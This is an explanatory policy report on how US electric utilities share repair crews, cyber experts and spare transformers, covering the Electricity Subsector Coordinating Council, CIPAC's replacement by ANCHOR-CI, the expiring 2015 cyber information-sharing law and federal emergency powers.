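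### Free-riding and thin staffing

A utility that often borrowed crews and never lent them would be the obvious free-rider. It would have to pay for every crew, but other utilities' customers would wait longer for repairs while their own crews were away. A utility can also free-ride less visibly by employing too few lineworkers and relying on the network to make up the difference. It then needs help more often and has fewer people to offer. None of the three forms requires a minimum workforce.

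The way utilities recover costs may encourage them to borrow workers rather than hire more. Using the assumed figures from the Nashville example, an employee costs $150,000 a year and a borrowed worker costs $2,400 a day, so hiring is cheaper if the utility needs the extra worker for more than about 62 days a year. If FEMA pays 75% of the borrowed worker's cost, the state and the utility together pay only $600 a day, and the break-even point rises to 250 days, a full working year. The subsidy favours borrowing, but it applies only in declared disasters, so no utility could plan its whole workforce around it.

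Investor-owned utilities face a similar temptation, even without FEMA money. Regulators usually set ordinary rates in advance, so a company that trims its payroll may keep the savings until the next review. It can recover storm costs through a separate charge, as in Florida. FPL's small payroll share does not show that it had too few lineworkers, since three hurricanes in one season would overwhelm any workforce of sensible size. To judge its staffing, we would need its record in ordinary storms, when little outside help arrives.

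The industry replies that borrowing crews is part of the plan. The Edison Electric Institute's *Mutual Assistance 5 Things to Know* calls it essential to restoration and contingency planning, and the cost of staffing for the worst day supports that view. NRECA argues that without federal aid, many cooperative members would face much higher rates. LPPC's *FEMA Reform* adds that utilities cannot insure most of their restoration costs. These are good reasons to share the cost of a catastrophe, but they don't show that a utility has enough people for a bad thunderstorm, which is the question New York's regulator pressed after Isaias.

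### Competing for contractors

Repayment at cost applies to a utility's own employees. Contractors work for profit and, under the investor-owned form, negotiate terms with the utility that needs them. When several utilities call the same firms, each has a reason to offer more than the others. Higher pay might bring in crews from farther away, but over a day or two it mostly determines which utility gets the crews already available.

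A large company that expects to recover its costs can probably outbid a small cooperative that fears FEMA will reject part of the bill. FEMA pays only what it considers reasonable. It allows contracts without competitive bidding only while the emergency lasts, and contracts for time and materials need a ceiling price. It also reimburses contracts that a utility put out to bid before the storm, provided they cover the work done. A small utility that signs early therefore fixes its price and is more likely to be repaid.

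Ford-Green, Gatlin and colleagues (2026), who work for Florida's state commission, recommended accepting $832.4 million in contractor costs, including tree clearing, for Duke Energy Florida. That was 84% of the utility's $992.6 million storm bill. Contractors, lent crews and tree clearing made up 70% of FPL's.

We can't tell from these totals how far competition raised prices. FPL's contractor figure combines private firms with utility crews lent at cost, and a high total could reflect more hours, more workers or higher rates. During the review of Duke's bill, the company found a $510,514 overpayment to one vendor while answering staff questions. Duke proposed to credit the money in a later storm case, but the commission's staff wanted it taken off this bill. Such reviews catch mistaken invoices, but they do less about a correct invoice at a very high rate, which a utility may have accepted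 to avoid leaving customers without power for another week.

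## What does the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council do?

The ESCC is a standing forum where utility chief executives and senior federal officials plan for emergencies and talk to each other during them. It does not command repair crews and cannot bind any utility, so its value depends on what the executives can promise for their own companies and what the officials have the power to do for those companies.

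### Origins and structure

In 2010 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a panel that advises the President, recommended a dialogue between the government and power company chief executives about risks that could do exceptional damage to the grid. The ESCC's *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* of August 2013 bases the council's mission on that recommendation. Much of the mission concerns information. For example, the council was to encourage the government to declassify threat information and to help the right people in the industry get access to information that stayed classified.

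The ESCC's *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2023), which the co-chairs approved in May 2023, sets the council's current rules. It cut the council from 30 members to 27 and changed who sits on it.

| Seats held by | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| EEI and investor-owned companies | 14 | 14 |
| APPA and public power utilities | 5 | 5 |
| NRECA and cooperatives | 5 | 5 |
| Canadian electricity association | 1 | 2 |
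| American Clean Power Association | 0 | 1 |
| NERC, the reliability standards body | 1 | 0 |
| Regional grid operators | 1 | 0 |
| Independent power producers | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear industry | 1 | 0 |
| NIAC | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 27 |

In 2013 the last five groups in the table each had a seat on the steering committee that set the council's direction. They have no reserved seats under the 2023 charter, but the council can still consult NERC, the grid operators and power producers as non-voting advisers.

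Three co-chairs now lead the council, one from each ownership type. The head of each trade association appoints its co-chair and reviews the choice every two years. The co-chairs and the three association heads form an executive committee, which develops topics for the council and can set up working groups. Association staff run the secretariat, which handles communication among members, federal agencies and other organizations. In April 2026 the co-chairs were the chief executives of American Electric Power (investor-owned), Nebraska Public Power District (publicly owned) and Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association (a cooperative).

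The charter describes the council as voluntary, self-governed and "non-advocacy", and no federal agency regulates it. DOE affirms that the membership reflects the industry, but the associations choose the members. The charter gives the council no power to order a utility to send crews, spend money or follow advice. A chief executive who attends can commit her own company, but only because she runs it.

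### What happens in a crisis

The council normally tries to give members at least 10 business days' notice of a meeting, but the co-chairs can call one on short notice to prepare for an event of national significance, such as a major hurricane three days from the Gulf Coast. Members can join online. The 2013 charter had no such exception for short notice, although it asked for the 10 days only "if possible".

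DOE is the energy industry's lead federal agency, or Sector Risk Management Agency, and heads the Energy Government Coordinating Council (EGCC), the ESCC's official government counterpart. Under the charter that CISA (2023) published for the wider partnership, such government councils can include state, local, tribal and territorial representatives as well as federal ones. The ESCC also works closely with the White House, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), federal law enforcement and the intelligence agencies, according to its April 2026 brochure.

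The ESCC Playbook assigns roles to the council's members and to the organizations that protect the grid and restore power, both in ordinary times and in emergencies. Its purpose is to keep senior executives and officials in touch with each other.

Executives on such a call have the most reason to raise problems that utilities lack the authority to solve. Repair convoys may need exemptions from truck rules, a cleared road or faster passage through customs. During a wildfire, a utility may have to reach power lines that cross federal land, and the council's wildfire group has worked with the US Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management on faster procedures for getting access. Industry and government also try to agree on what to tell the public, which the council calls "unity of message".

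If chief executives learn during a call that the Gulf utilities are 3,000 lineworkers short, one of them can immediately offer 200 from her company. The mutual assistance networks would still match those workers to a utility. If nobody offered the other 2,800, the council could appeal to its members but could not assign anyone. DOE has emergency powers over power plants and transmission connections, but the council does not share them.

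The council can do more on its own when the industry needs shared guidance. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it assembled a team of more than 300 volunteers from utilities, government and related industries. According to the council's own brochure, the team produced a resource guide within days and revised it through ten versions. This kind of work suits such a body because one company can copy another's plan for keeping control-room staff healthy without giving up any of its own workers.

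### What they discussed in June 2025

Council meetings are private, but the agenda for one became public as an exhibit in a lawsuit, *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy*. The agenda, ESCC and EGCC's *Joint Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) & Energy Government Coordinating Council (EGCC)* (2025), is for a meeting at DOE's headquarters on 27 June 2025.

| Session | Minutes |
|---|---|
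| Briefing and discussion classified Secret | 90 |
| Briefing and discussion classified Top Secret, with further access restrictions | 60 |
| Welcome and opening remarks | 10 |
| Energy dominance and resource adequacy | 50 |
| Emergency preparedness and response | 45 |
| Grid security and national defence | 45 |
| Action items and next steps | 15 |

Classified discussion took up nearly half of the scheduled 315 minutes. That fits the council's original purpose, since chief executives cannot plan for a threat that officials are unable to describe to them. (The 2013 charter did not require members to hold a security clearance, so some may have had to miss the morning.)

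The longest unclassified session was about energy policy, including resource adequacy (having enough power plants and other supply to meet demand) and "energy dominance" (the Trump administration's name for its programme of expanding energy production). Emergency response, the subject closest to mutual assistance, got 45 minutes. The agenda shows that the council discusses policy as well as disasters, though it doesn't record what people said, and one meeting may not be typical.

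### Sharing and analysing warnings

Chief executives need other people to collect and check their information. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC operates, circulates warnings about cyber and physical threats among utilities. DOE's Energy Threat Analysis Center (ETAC) brings government and industry experts together to analyse threats. According to the Department of Energy (2026), it combines industry data with government information to help both identify and disrupt threats.

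For instance, a utility might find an unexplained login on a computer that controls a substation. It could report the login to the E-ISAC, which could warn other utilities to look for the same thing. ETAC's experts might then compare the technical details with government intelligence and conclude that a foreign state was behind it. Most reports presumably never reach the ESCC, but it could bring chief executives and officials together to decide how to respond if the intrusion threatened the grid as a whole.

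The division of labour keeps executives out of routine technical work, but it also adds handovers where a warning can stall. DOE is trying to shorten at least one of them with a new building in Colorado where ETAC's government and industry partners will be able to work side by side. Officials broke ground on it in August 2026.

### Rehearsing a national emergency

Every two years the E-ISAC runs GridEx, which APPA describes as North America's largest exercise in cyber and physical grid security. Organizations first respond from their own offices to a simulated attack. Senior executives and officials then talk through the decisions they would face, in what is called a tabletop exercise. More than 370 organizations took part in the most recent exercise, GridEx VIII, on 18 and 19 November 2025, and the tabletop followed on the 20th. Participation rose 48% from 2023.

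The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). NERC and the E-ISAC drew several recommendations from the exercise:

- Military bases in the US and Canada should work with industry to establish how much reliable power critical defence sites need, and what threatens it.
- The ESCC and the reliability coordinators should improve their communication so that they can keep coordinating in a large emergency.
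- Federal agencies should work with industry to identify technology that can lawfully be used against drones, and clarify what help the government can give.

The recommendation on communication matters most for judging the council. Reliability coordinators oversee the high-voltage grid in each region in real time, so they would know before most chief executives which lines had failed and which areas were close to a blackout. If they lost touch with the ESCC, executives and officials could make national decisions using outdated information about the grid. Regional grid operators, some of which act as reliability coordinators, are among the groups that have had no reserved seat on the council since 2023. We can't tell whether that change in seats caused the communication weakness. APPA also reported a recommendation on communication after the 2023 exercise, but it concerned data passing between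 control centres.

GridEx tests whether people know whom to call and what to ask. Because companies don't actually give anything up in a simulation, the exercise can't test whether they would share scarce staff or equipment while their own networks were under attack.

### The legal right to meet in private

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) usually applies when federal officials set up or use a group of outsiders to get joint advice. It generally requires public notice, open meetings, balanced membership and public records. These rules would make it very hard for utilities to discuss which substations an attacker could most easily destroy.

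DHS dealt with this in March 2006 by creating the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempting it from the Act, according to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023). CIPAC covered the councils of the various infrastructure sectors and allowed industry councils to meet officials privately at short notice and choose members for their expertise. Government records remained subject to the Freedom of Information Act, as a former CISA staff member stresses in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*.

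Congress had given DHS the power to make such exemptions but had never written CIPAC itself into law, so a later secretary could end it, as Kristi Noem did in March 2025. Smart Cities Dive reported that the administration gave little explanation beyond saying that CIPAC was not flexible enough for current threats. Noem's order also covered the government's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra, *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*.

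The gap lasted almost 16 months. The oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington. Representatives of several industries told reporters that they had stopped raising some sensitive subjects with officials.

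The visible effects were smaller for electricity. The June 2025 meeting, held more than three months after CIPAC ended, included two classified sessions, and the GridEx tabletop went ahead that November. The ESCC is a private body and did not need CIPAC to exist. Officials can also generally brief executives, or hear their individual opinions, without creating an advisory committee, but asking the group for joint recommendations risked creating one. Executives may therefore have been more guarded that year, but the agenda and the exercise aren't evidence either way.

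### Who chooses the members now?

On 1 July 2026, DHS published a Federal Register notice of CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). ANCHOR-CI lets CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, oversee councils for single sectors, problems that cross sectors, industries that do not fit the sector list, and regions. According to a Rural Health Information Hub summary of the notice, the councils give group advice to the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director.

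Accounts differ on how much control the industries keep. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes the industry councils as self-organized and self-governed, nearly the same wording as CIPAC's charter. But the reports that detail the new membership rules agree that CISA makes the final decisions. According to FDD, agencies such as DOE can recommend members, and CISA's director gives final approval. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that CISA must also approve each council and its leaders. The CyberScoop commentary adds that the director can remove members.

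These descriptions are compatible if an industry can organize a council and propose its members while CISA decides whom to accept. That is the most likely reading, and it means a significant loss of independence, because under the ESCC's own charter the trade associations appoint members and DOE only affirms the result. If the council wants the new exemption, CISA's director could apparently reject one of its chief executives or add someone the associations did not choose. The ESCC could still meet as a private body with members of its choice, but its joint advice to officials might then fall under FACA again.

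FDD sees an advantage in this because CISA could assemble the right people quickly as a threat emerged, instead of waiting for an industry to reach consensus. Murray worries that federal control could slow the councils down and make discussion less candid. Whether federal control helps or hurts probably depends on how often the director overrules an industry. Detailed bylaws would help, but Murray notes that the notice leaves out many of the procedures that CIPAC's charter contained.

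Sources also disagree about legal protection. FDD writes that ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protection. They may be referring to different protections. The exemption that allows private meetings has clearly carried over, but it does not by itself prevent a regulator or a customer from taking action over what a company reveals. It is also not an antitrust safe harbour, a rule that protects specified cooperation between competitors. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing centre, told Smart Cities Dive that fear of legal exposure often stops companies from sharing details of cyber incidents.

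ANCHOR-CI runs for two years at a time, and the secretary can renew it. News coverage through November 2026 does not make clear whether CISA has approved an electricity council under the new rules. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reported that the agency has picked about 100 important infrastructure companies for direct talks on cybersecurity. Talks with one company at a time avoid the problem of group advice, but they cannot produce a common plan for an industry.

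### A private alliance

Some large companies have also formed their own forum, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry-led non-profit launched in February 2026 for planning and crisis management across sectors. Its nine founders came from finance, communications and energy, and four were utility companies: Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. All four had executives on the ESCC in April 2026.

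*New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) links the Alliance to some operators' declining faith that the federal government is willing and able to help them. But according to the Alliance's launch statement, it grew out of the Tri-Sector Executive Working Group, which had existed for more than a decade, so the end of CIPAC can't fully explain why the Alliance was formed. The ESCC coordinates one industry with the government, while the Alliance is meant to help banks, telephone companies and utilities plan for a crisis that hits them all at once.

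The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure grew to nearly 50 companies in six sectors within the year. On 25 November, chief executives from six more sectors joined, including chemicals, food and healthcare, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. The same day, the alliance issued guidance to help companies prepare for more cyberattacks as attackers use AI. Its advice to chief executives included deciding which assets matter most and testing how their companies would respond and recover, according to the headline of Geller (2026), *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*.

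The Alliance shows that companies can quickly expand a forum when they want one. It is less useful as a substitute for government, because it can't declassify intelligence or waive a transport rule. It describes itself as working with officials and the existing coordinating councils. T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response* lists only investor-owned companies, or parts of them, among the Alliance's utility members, so the Alliance may also do little for a town of 5,000 people with its own power lines.

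### Criticism of the council

Outsiders can learn very little about what the ESCC discusses. Its defenders have a strong argument for secrecy about attacks, since publishing a list of weak points would help the attackers. That argument doesn't apply to the unclassified session in June 2025 on whether the country should build more power plants, and of what kind, which is a public question in which utilities have large financial interests. The council and DOE could publish agendas and short summaries of such sessions without revealing weak points in the grid. Freedom of Information requests help somewhat, but they are slow and cover only records the government holds.

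A related concern is the trade associations' control of the council. They appoint almost everyone on it, hold half of the executive committee's seats and supply the secretariat, and they also lobby the government outside the council. The label "non-advocacy" is hard to reconcile with a charter that also has the council advise officials on how policies affect the industry, although explaining a policy's effects is different from campaigning against it. Members have no term limits, and the CyberScoop commentary complains that the membership of sector councils in general could stagnate and that some made it hard for newcomers to join.

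The practical argument for the associations' role is that someone has to reach more than 3,000 utilities quickly, and the associations already have the staff and contact lists. In April 2026, association leaders also held only four of the council's 27 seats, and the heads of power companies or grid organizations held the other 23. The government could choose the members instead, as CISA is apparently now allowed to do, but companies might then worry about losing their seat if they spoke frankly.

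Whether small utilities have too little say depends on whether we compare their seats with the customers they serve or with the number of utilities. Investor-owned companies serve 66% of US customers and, together with EEI, hold 52% of the seats. Public power and the cooperatives each hold about 19% of the seats and serve 15% and 13% of customers, so they have more than their share by that measure. They also have equal numbers on the executive committee. But investor-owned companies make up fewer than 6% of utilities, so public power and the cooperatives have less than their share when measured by the number of utilities.

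The public power members in 2026 included the head of Wakefield Municipal Gas & Light, which serves a single Massachusetts town. But all four cooperative executives ran organizations that generate power, transmit it or manage the grid for groups of local cooperatives. None ran a local cooperative that delivers power to homes, although those make up more than nine-tenths of NRECA's utility members. The regional organizations answer to the local ones, and their executives probably understand local problems well, but they are less likely to know firsthand how a utility with six lineworkers handles an ice storm.

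Customers have no seats on the council. Public power utilities and cooperatives can say they represent their customers, who own them directly or through a local government, and state and local officials can speak for the public through DOE's council. This representation is indirect, and it is weakest for the two-thirds of customers whose utility belongs to shareholders. That hardly matters for a decision about road access after a hurricane, because customers and utilities both want power restored. It matters more when executives and officials discuss which areas should get power first or which costs will end up on customers' bills.

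## Does mutual assistance work for cyberattacks and scarce equipment?

Utilities have extended mutual assistance to cyberattacks and to large transformers, but they had to adapt it in both cases. Lending cyber experts is voluntary, like lending repair crews, and there is very little public evidence of how well it works. For transformers, about 50 utilities have signed a contract that obliges them to sell spares to one another, but the obligation applies only after certain terrorist attacks.

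### How Cyber Mutual Assistance works

The ESCC recommended a Cyber Mutual Assistance (CMA) programme after studying destructive attacks overseas and the results of exercises in North America. The programme's first part was a pool of utility cyber experts, according to the council's *The ESCC's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*.

A utility has to join the pool before it can ask for help. Joining is free, and NRECA tells its members that cooperatives of any size can take part. To join, a utility signs a non-disclosure agreement and names a senior employee as its coordinator. The coordinator must understand the utility's computers and control systems well enough to judge what help it needs or can offer, and must have the authority to act on the utility's behalf.

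Suppose a small cooperative finds an intruder in the computers that run its substations. Its coordinator can ask one other coordinator for help, or several, or the whole pool. Each of them checks what people, services or equipment their company can spare and decides whether to offer any. Help under the programme is meant to be short-term and advisory, so visitors would probably help trace the intruder and leave most of the repair to the cooperative's own staff. The cooperative then reimburses the helpers' expenses.

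The ESCC's description includes no formula for dividing experts when several utilities ask at once, whereas RAMP-UP has one for repair crews.

Members also benefit between emergencies. The American Public Power Association's *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* lists alerts from other members, briefings on new threats, playbooks and help improving defences. Coordinators can meet in person twice a year, according to the association's sign-up page, so they may already know the person they call in a crisis.

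The programme has more than 190 members, which serve over 85% of US electricity and natural gas customers, according to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *ESCC Brochure* of April 2026. In December 2025 the Edison Electric Institute, which manages the programme, gave lower figures: more than 80% for electricity and roughly 75% for gas. Even if all the members were US electric utilities, they would make up only about 6% of the roughly 3,000 in the country. Most large companies have evidently joined, but most small utilities probably have not.

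### What members promise each other

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *Mutual Non-Disclosure and Use of Information Agreement* (2016) treats nearly everything that passes between members as confidential, including requests for help and whatever a visitor sees on a computer screen. Members can use the information only for the programme, or to defend their own systems if an attack threatens them. An expert who discovers how the intruder got into the cooperative can therefore have her own company check for the same weakness that night, but she would need the cooperative's permission to warn a utility outside the programme.

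Courts and public records laws can still force disclosure. A member that receives a subpoena has five business days to tell the others, and must then wait seven more before complying so that they have time to object. Public records requests matter most to city-owned utilities, which must withhold the information unless their lawyers conclude in writing that the law requires its release.

A member can leave with ten days' notice, but its duty of confidentiality lasts another ten years. Changing the agreement requires the written consent of all 190 members, so it would be hard to update.

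The agreement has no terms on payment, supervision or damage, so it doesn't determine who pays if a visiting expert changes a setting and blacks out a town. The storm agreement among investor-owned utilities puts most such costs on the host. Two CMA members that want the same certainty need another contract, ideally written before an attack.

### Why cyber help is harder to lend

In March 2016, three months before the date of that agreement, the Army Cyber Institute brought utilities, officials and researchers together at West Point to discuss how cyber assistance might work. *Cyber Mutual Assistance Workshop Report* (Monken, Maymi and colleagues, 2018) presents the results. At the time of the workshop, regional mutual assistance groups lent only routine resources such as line crews, bucket trucks, poles and wire.

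Lineworkers can repair another company's poles after a short briefing because distribution lines are similar. Control systems vary more, and many contain old software that their owners have adapted to their own networks. Mistakes also have physical consequences. Office staff can usually install a software patch with only a brief interruption, but patching a substation's controls might cut power to the area, and a wrong setting could even destroy a generator.

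The workshop's participants named 52 skills that a cyber assistance agreement might need to cover. Thirty were standard cybersecurity skills, such as analysing malicious software, and ten concerned industrial equipment and the grid. The other 12 included leading a mixed team and helping office computer staff and control engineers work together. A utility that asks only for "a cyber expert" could easily get someone without the skills it needs.

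Cyber experts who come to help also need access to secrets, which may include passwords and a map of the network, whereas anyone driving past can see a broken pole. The non-disclosure agreement gives the host a legal remedy if a visitor leaks these secrets, but by then an attacker might have them. Hosts may therefore want background checks, which take time unless someone has done them in advance.

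The attack may also still be spreading, and potential helpers may be targets themselves. Suppose 100 utilities each employ five control-system experts. If a hurricane threatens ten utilities, the other 90 have 450 experts who could travel. If an intruder is instead exploiting a flaw in control software that 80 of the utilities use, those 80 will probably keep their experts at home until they have checked their own networks. That leaves 100 experts at the other 20 utilities, who are the least likely to know the software.

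Sharing information avoids much of this problem. A utility that explains how an intruder got in can help every other member without lending any staff, so alerts may be more useful than visiting experts in a widespread attack.

It can also be unclear who is in charge. The workshop's participants asked who would lead the response if an attack hit a company that supplies a military base, and whether the base would come before other customers. Investigators and utilities may also want different things. Testifying to Congress for EEI, Aaronson (2026, *Statement of Scott I. Aaronson*) warned that an agency might ask a utility to let a threat persist so officials could study it. He argued that the law gives utilities that agree too little protection from lawsuits.

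There is no well-documented case of CMA members helping one another through a large attack. EEI told Congress in December 2025 that the programme "stands ready", and APPA's summary marks the programme's tenth year, but neither gives an example of such help. Members must keep requests confidential, so they may have helped one another in smaller incidents without outsiders knowing. Either way, the record can't show that the programme would cope with an attack on many utilities at once.

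### Legal permission to share and help

Regulators can remove some legal obstacles in advance. In New York, utilities need the state commission's approval to transfer certain property, including equipment that another utility might need after an attack. In February 2021, several of them asked for permission to transfer or lease equipment to other CMA members, and the commission agreed on 15 July (Paul, 2021, *New York clears gas, electric utilities to share assets during cyberattacks*). The decision took five months, which is far too long for a utility already under attack. The approval does not require utilities to help. At the time, CMA had 155 participants besides the New York companies.

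Antitrust law is a wider concern because it restricts what competitors can agree on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, published by GovInfo, exempts companies that share cyber threat information for defensive purposes, as well as "assistance relating to the prevention, investigation, or mitigation of a cybersecurity threat". One company can therefore lend another an expert to investigate an intrusion without breaking antitrust law, as long as the purpose is cybersecurity. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2016) explains that the exemption covers federal and state antitrust law. It doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets.

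The Act's protection from lawsuits is narrower. It covers companies that monitor their networks or share threat information, according to the liability section on GovInfo, but not damage that a visiting expert causes. To get this protection when sharing information with the federal government, companies generally have to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, although they can also talk to their own regulator. Public power utilities count as "private entities" under the Act, according to the American Public Power Association's *Grid Security Issue Brief* (2026), so they get the same limited protection.

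### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. A funding law of 12 November restored it until 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It then lapsed again until 3 February, when President Trump signed another funding law. That law extended the Act to 30 September 2026 and made the extension retroactive to the first expiry, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The extension protected companies that had shared information during the gaps, but they couldn't have known at the time that it would.

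Trump signed the latest stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. It funds the government and keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026. On 3 December, Congress still had not agreed on what would follow, The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported. The White House had suggested funding the government through 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Another stopgap could extend the Act again, as the earlier ones did.

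A longer renewal has wide support. The defence bill that the House passed would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But disputes over the Iran war and military spending could keep the bill from passing. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers fear Congress will fail to pass a defence bill for the first time in decades.

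Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a separate long-term bill. He wants to add an amendment stopping officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the Act, often called CISA 2015, with the agency CISA. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, which should make renewal easier.

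The uncertainty seems to have done limited harm so far. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. That is one person's impression, and established members have the most reason to keep sharing. Daniel also wants Congress to update the Act's definitions for AI, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers.

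### Sharing transformers

Large transformers connect power lines that run at different voltages, and a substation can't work without them. A utility can't replace one as easily as a pole. They take a long time to build and may come from overseas, according to *Petition of New York State Electric & Gas Corporation* (2025), in which two New York utilities, NYSEG and RG&E, asked to join a sharing programme. A spare has to match the voltages on both sides, so a neighbour's spare may be useless. Transformers are also hard to move, and the ESCC has drawn up a guide to transporting them quickly by rail, road and water in an emergency.

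EEI's Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP), which began in 2006, requires members to hold a set number of spare transformers and sell them to a member that qualifies. The programme groups members by the voltages of their equipment. Each year, every member calculates how much transformer capacity it would need after losing its five most critical substations at peak demand. Each group must hold enough spares to cover the member with the greatest need.

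The programme sets each member's part of that total by averaging its share of the group's combined need and its share of the group's installed capacity. The table shows an invented group of three utilities, with capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA).

| Utility | Need after losing five substations | Installed capacity | Spares it must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 8,000 | 675 |
| B | 900 | 8,000 | 525 |
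| C | 600 | 4,000 | 300 |
| Total | 3,000 | 20,000 | 1,500 |

Utility A has 50% of the combined need and 40% of the installed capacity, so it commits the average, 45%, of the group's 1,500 MVA of spares, or 675 MVA. If terrorists destroyed A's five substations, it would use its own 675 MVA first and buy the other 825 MVA from B and C, leaving both without committed spares. The three utilities would have needed 3,000 MVA of spares if they had prepared separately, so sharing halves the amount. But if the attack also destroyed B's five substations, A and B would need 2,400 MVA and the group would have only 1,500 MVA.

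The seller chooses whether to charge the transformer's book value or the cost of replacing it, and the buyer also pays for transport and the seller's tax on the sale. Utilities therefore can't bid up the price as they can with storm contractors. A seller can object if it has lost substations too, or if buyers keep calling on it and not on other members. A committee of 11 utility representatives settles disputes.

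A binding contract makes more sense for transformers than for crews. A utility that lends lineworkers gets them back within weeks, but one that sells a transformer may go without a spare until a manufacturer builds another. It would be most reluctant to sell just after an attack, when it might be the next target. Members must give two years' notice before leaving, so they can't leave as soon as a threat appears.

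The main weakness is that members don't have to sell until coordinated terrorism has destroyed a transmission substation or disabled it for a long time, and the President has declared a national or grid security emergency. Hurricane damage doesn't count, however severe. A cyberattack might count if it wrecked substations, but one that only locked a utility's office computers would not.

For other emergencies, utilities can use SpareConnect, which helps them find other utilities with suitable equipment. The owner can refuse to sell, so SpareConnect is closer to ordinary mutual assistance and is least reliable when everyone is worried about the same threat. Grid Assurance instead offers utilities access to a stockpile that they pay for in advance. They pay even in years when nothing breaks, but no utility has to give up its own spare to help another. A small utility that can't afford its own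 spare might also find it cheaper to pay for a share of one, if the stockpile contains the right type.

### AI-enabled attacks and Gold Eagle

Industry witnesses say that attackers are using AI, but they have given Congress few details. Aaronson's January 2026 testimony mentions it in a clause about less sophisticated attackers improving their abilities, and gives no example of an AI-enabled attack that cut power. Michael Coe, APPA's security vice president, was more specific in an interview that July, warning that some models let attackers prepare in days or weeks what once took months or years (S&P Global, 2026).

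On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a programme to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It uses advanced AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos and sends defenders in government and industry a prioritized list of threats and repairs. It grew out of an executive order of 2 June that set up a central channel between operators of critical infrastructure, the government and AI companies. The order also directed agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools.

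Gold Eagle, which the Treasury Department runs, also depends on the 2015 Act. Industry associations told House leaders in July that a lapse would put the programme "fundamentally at risk", according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). They were lobbying for the Act's extension, but they attributed the warning to the administration. Companies would have less reason to report their weaknesses to a clearinghouse if they might be sued for it.

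Coe pointed out that finding weaknesses faster helps only if utilities can also fix them faster. Monken and colleagues repeat a 2013 estimate that only 10% to 20% of companies installed the patches their control-system suppliers released. That figure may have improved, but the reasons for it probably remain. Small utilities lack staff, and some equipment can't be patched and has to be replaced. An AI model might find a flaw in a substation's controls overnight, but the utility may still have to wait for a planned outage to fix it.

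## What can the government order utilities to do?

Federal officials can order power plants to run, power lines to be connected, suppliers to fill urgent contracts first, and federal agencies to do disaster work. None of these powers clearly lets an official send one utility's line crews to work for another. DOE has used its authority over power plants far more since 2025, but in September 2026 a federal court ruled that it had exceeded that authority by keeping a Michigan coal plant open.

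### Four federal powers

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What officials can order | How long | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | War, or an emergency such as a power shortage | Secretary of Energy | Connecting facilities, and generating or delivering power | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law; otherwise no fixed limit | Whoever the companies agree should pay, or regulators decide |
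| Section 215A of the same Act | An attack or magnetic storm that harms critical parts of the grid, or is about to | President, then Secretary of Energy | Measures to protect or restore those parts | 15 days, renewable | Usually customers; defence sites pay for measures on lines that serve them |
| Defense Production Act priorities | A national defence need, including disaster response | President, through agencies such as DOE | Filling one contract before others | Until the supplier fills the contract | The buyer |
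| FEMA mission assignment | A disaster or emergency that the President has declared | FEMA, usually at a state's request | Work by a federal agency | Normally 60 days after the declaration, with extensions | FEMA, often with a state share of up to 25% |

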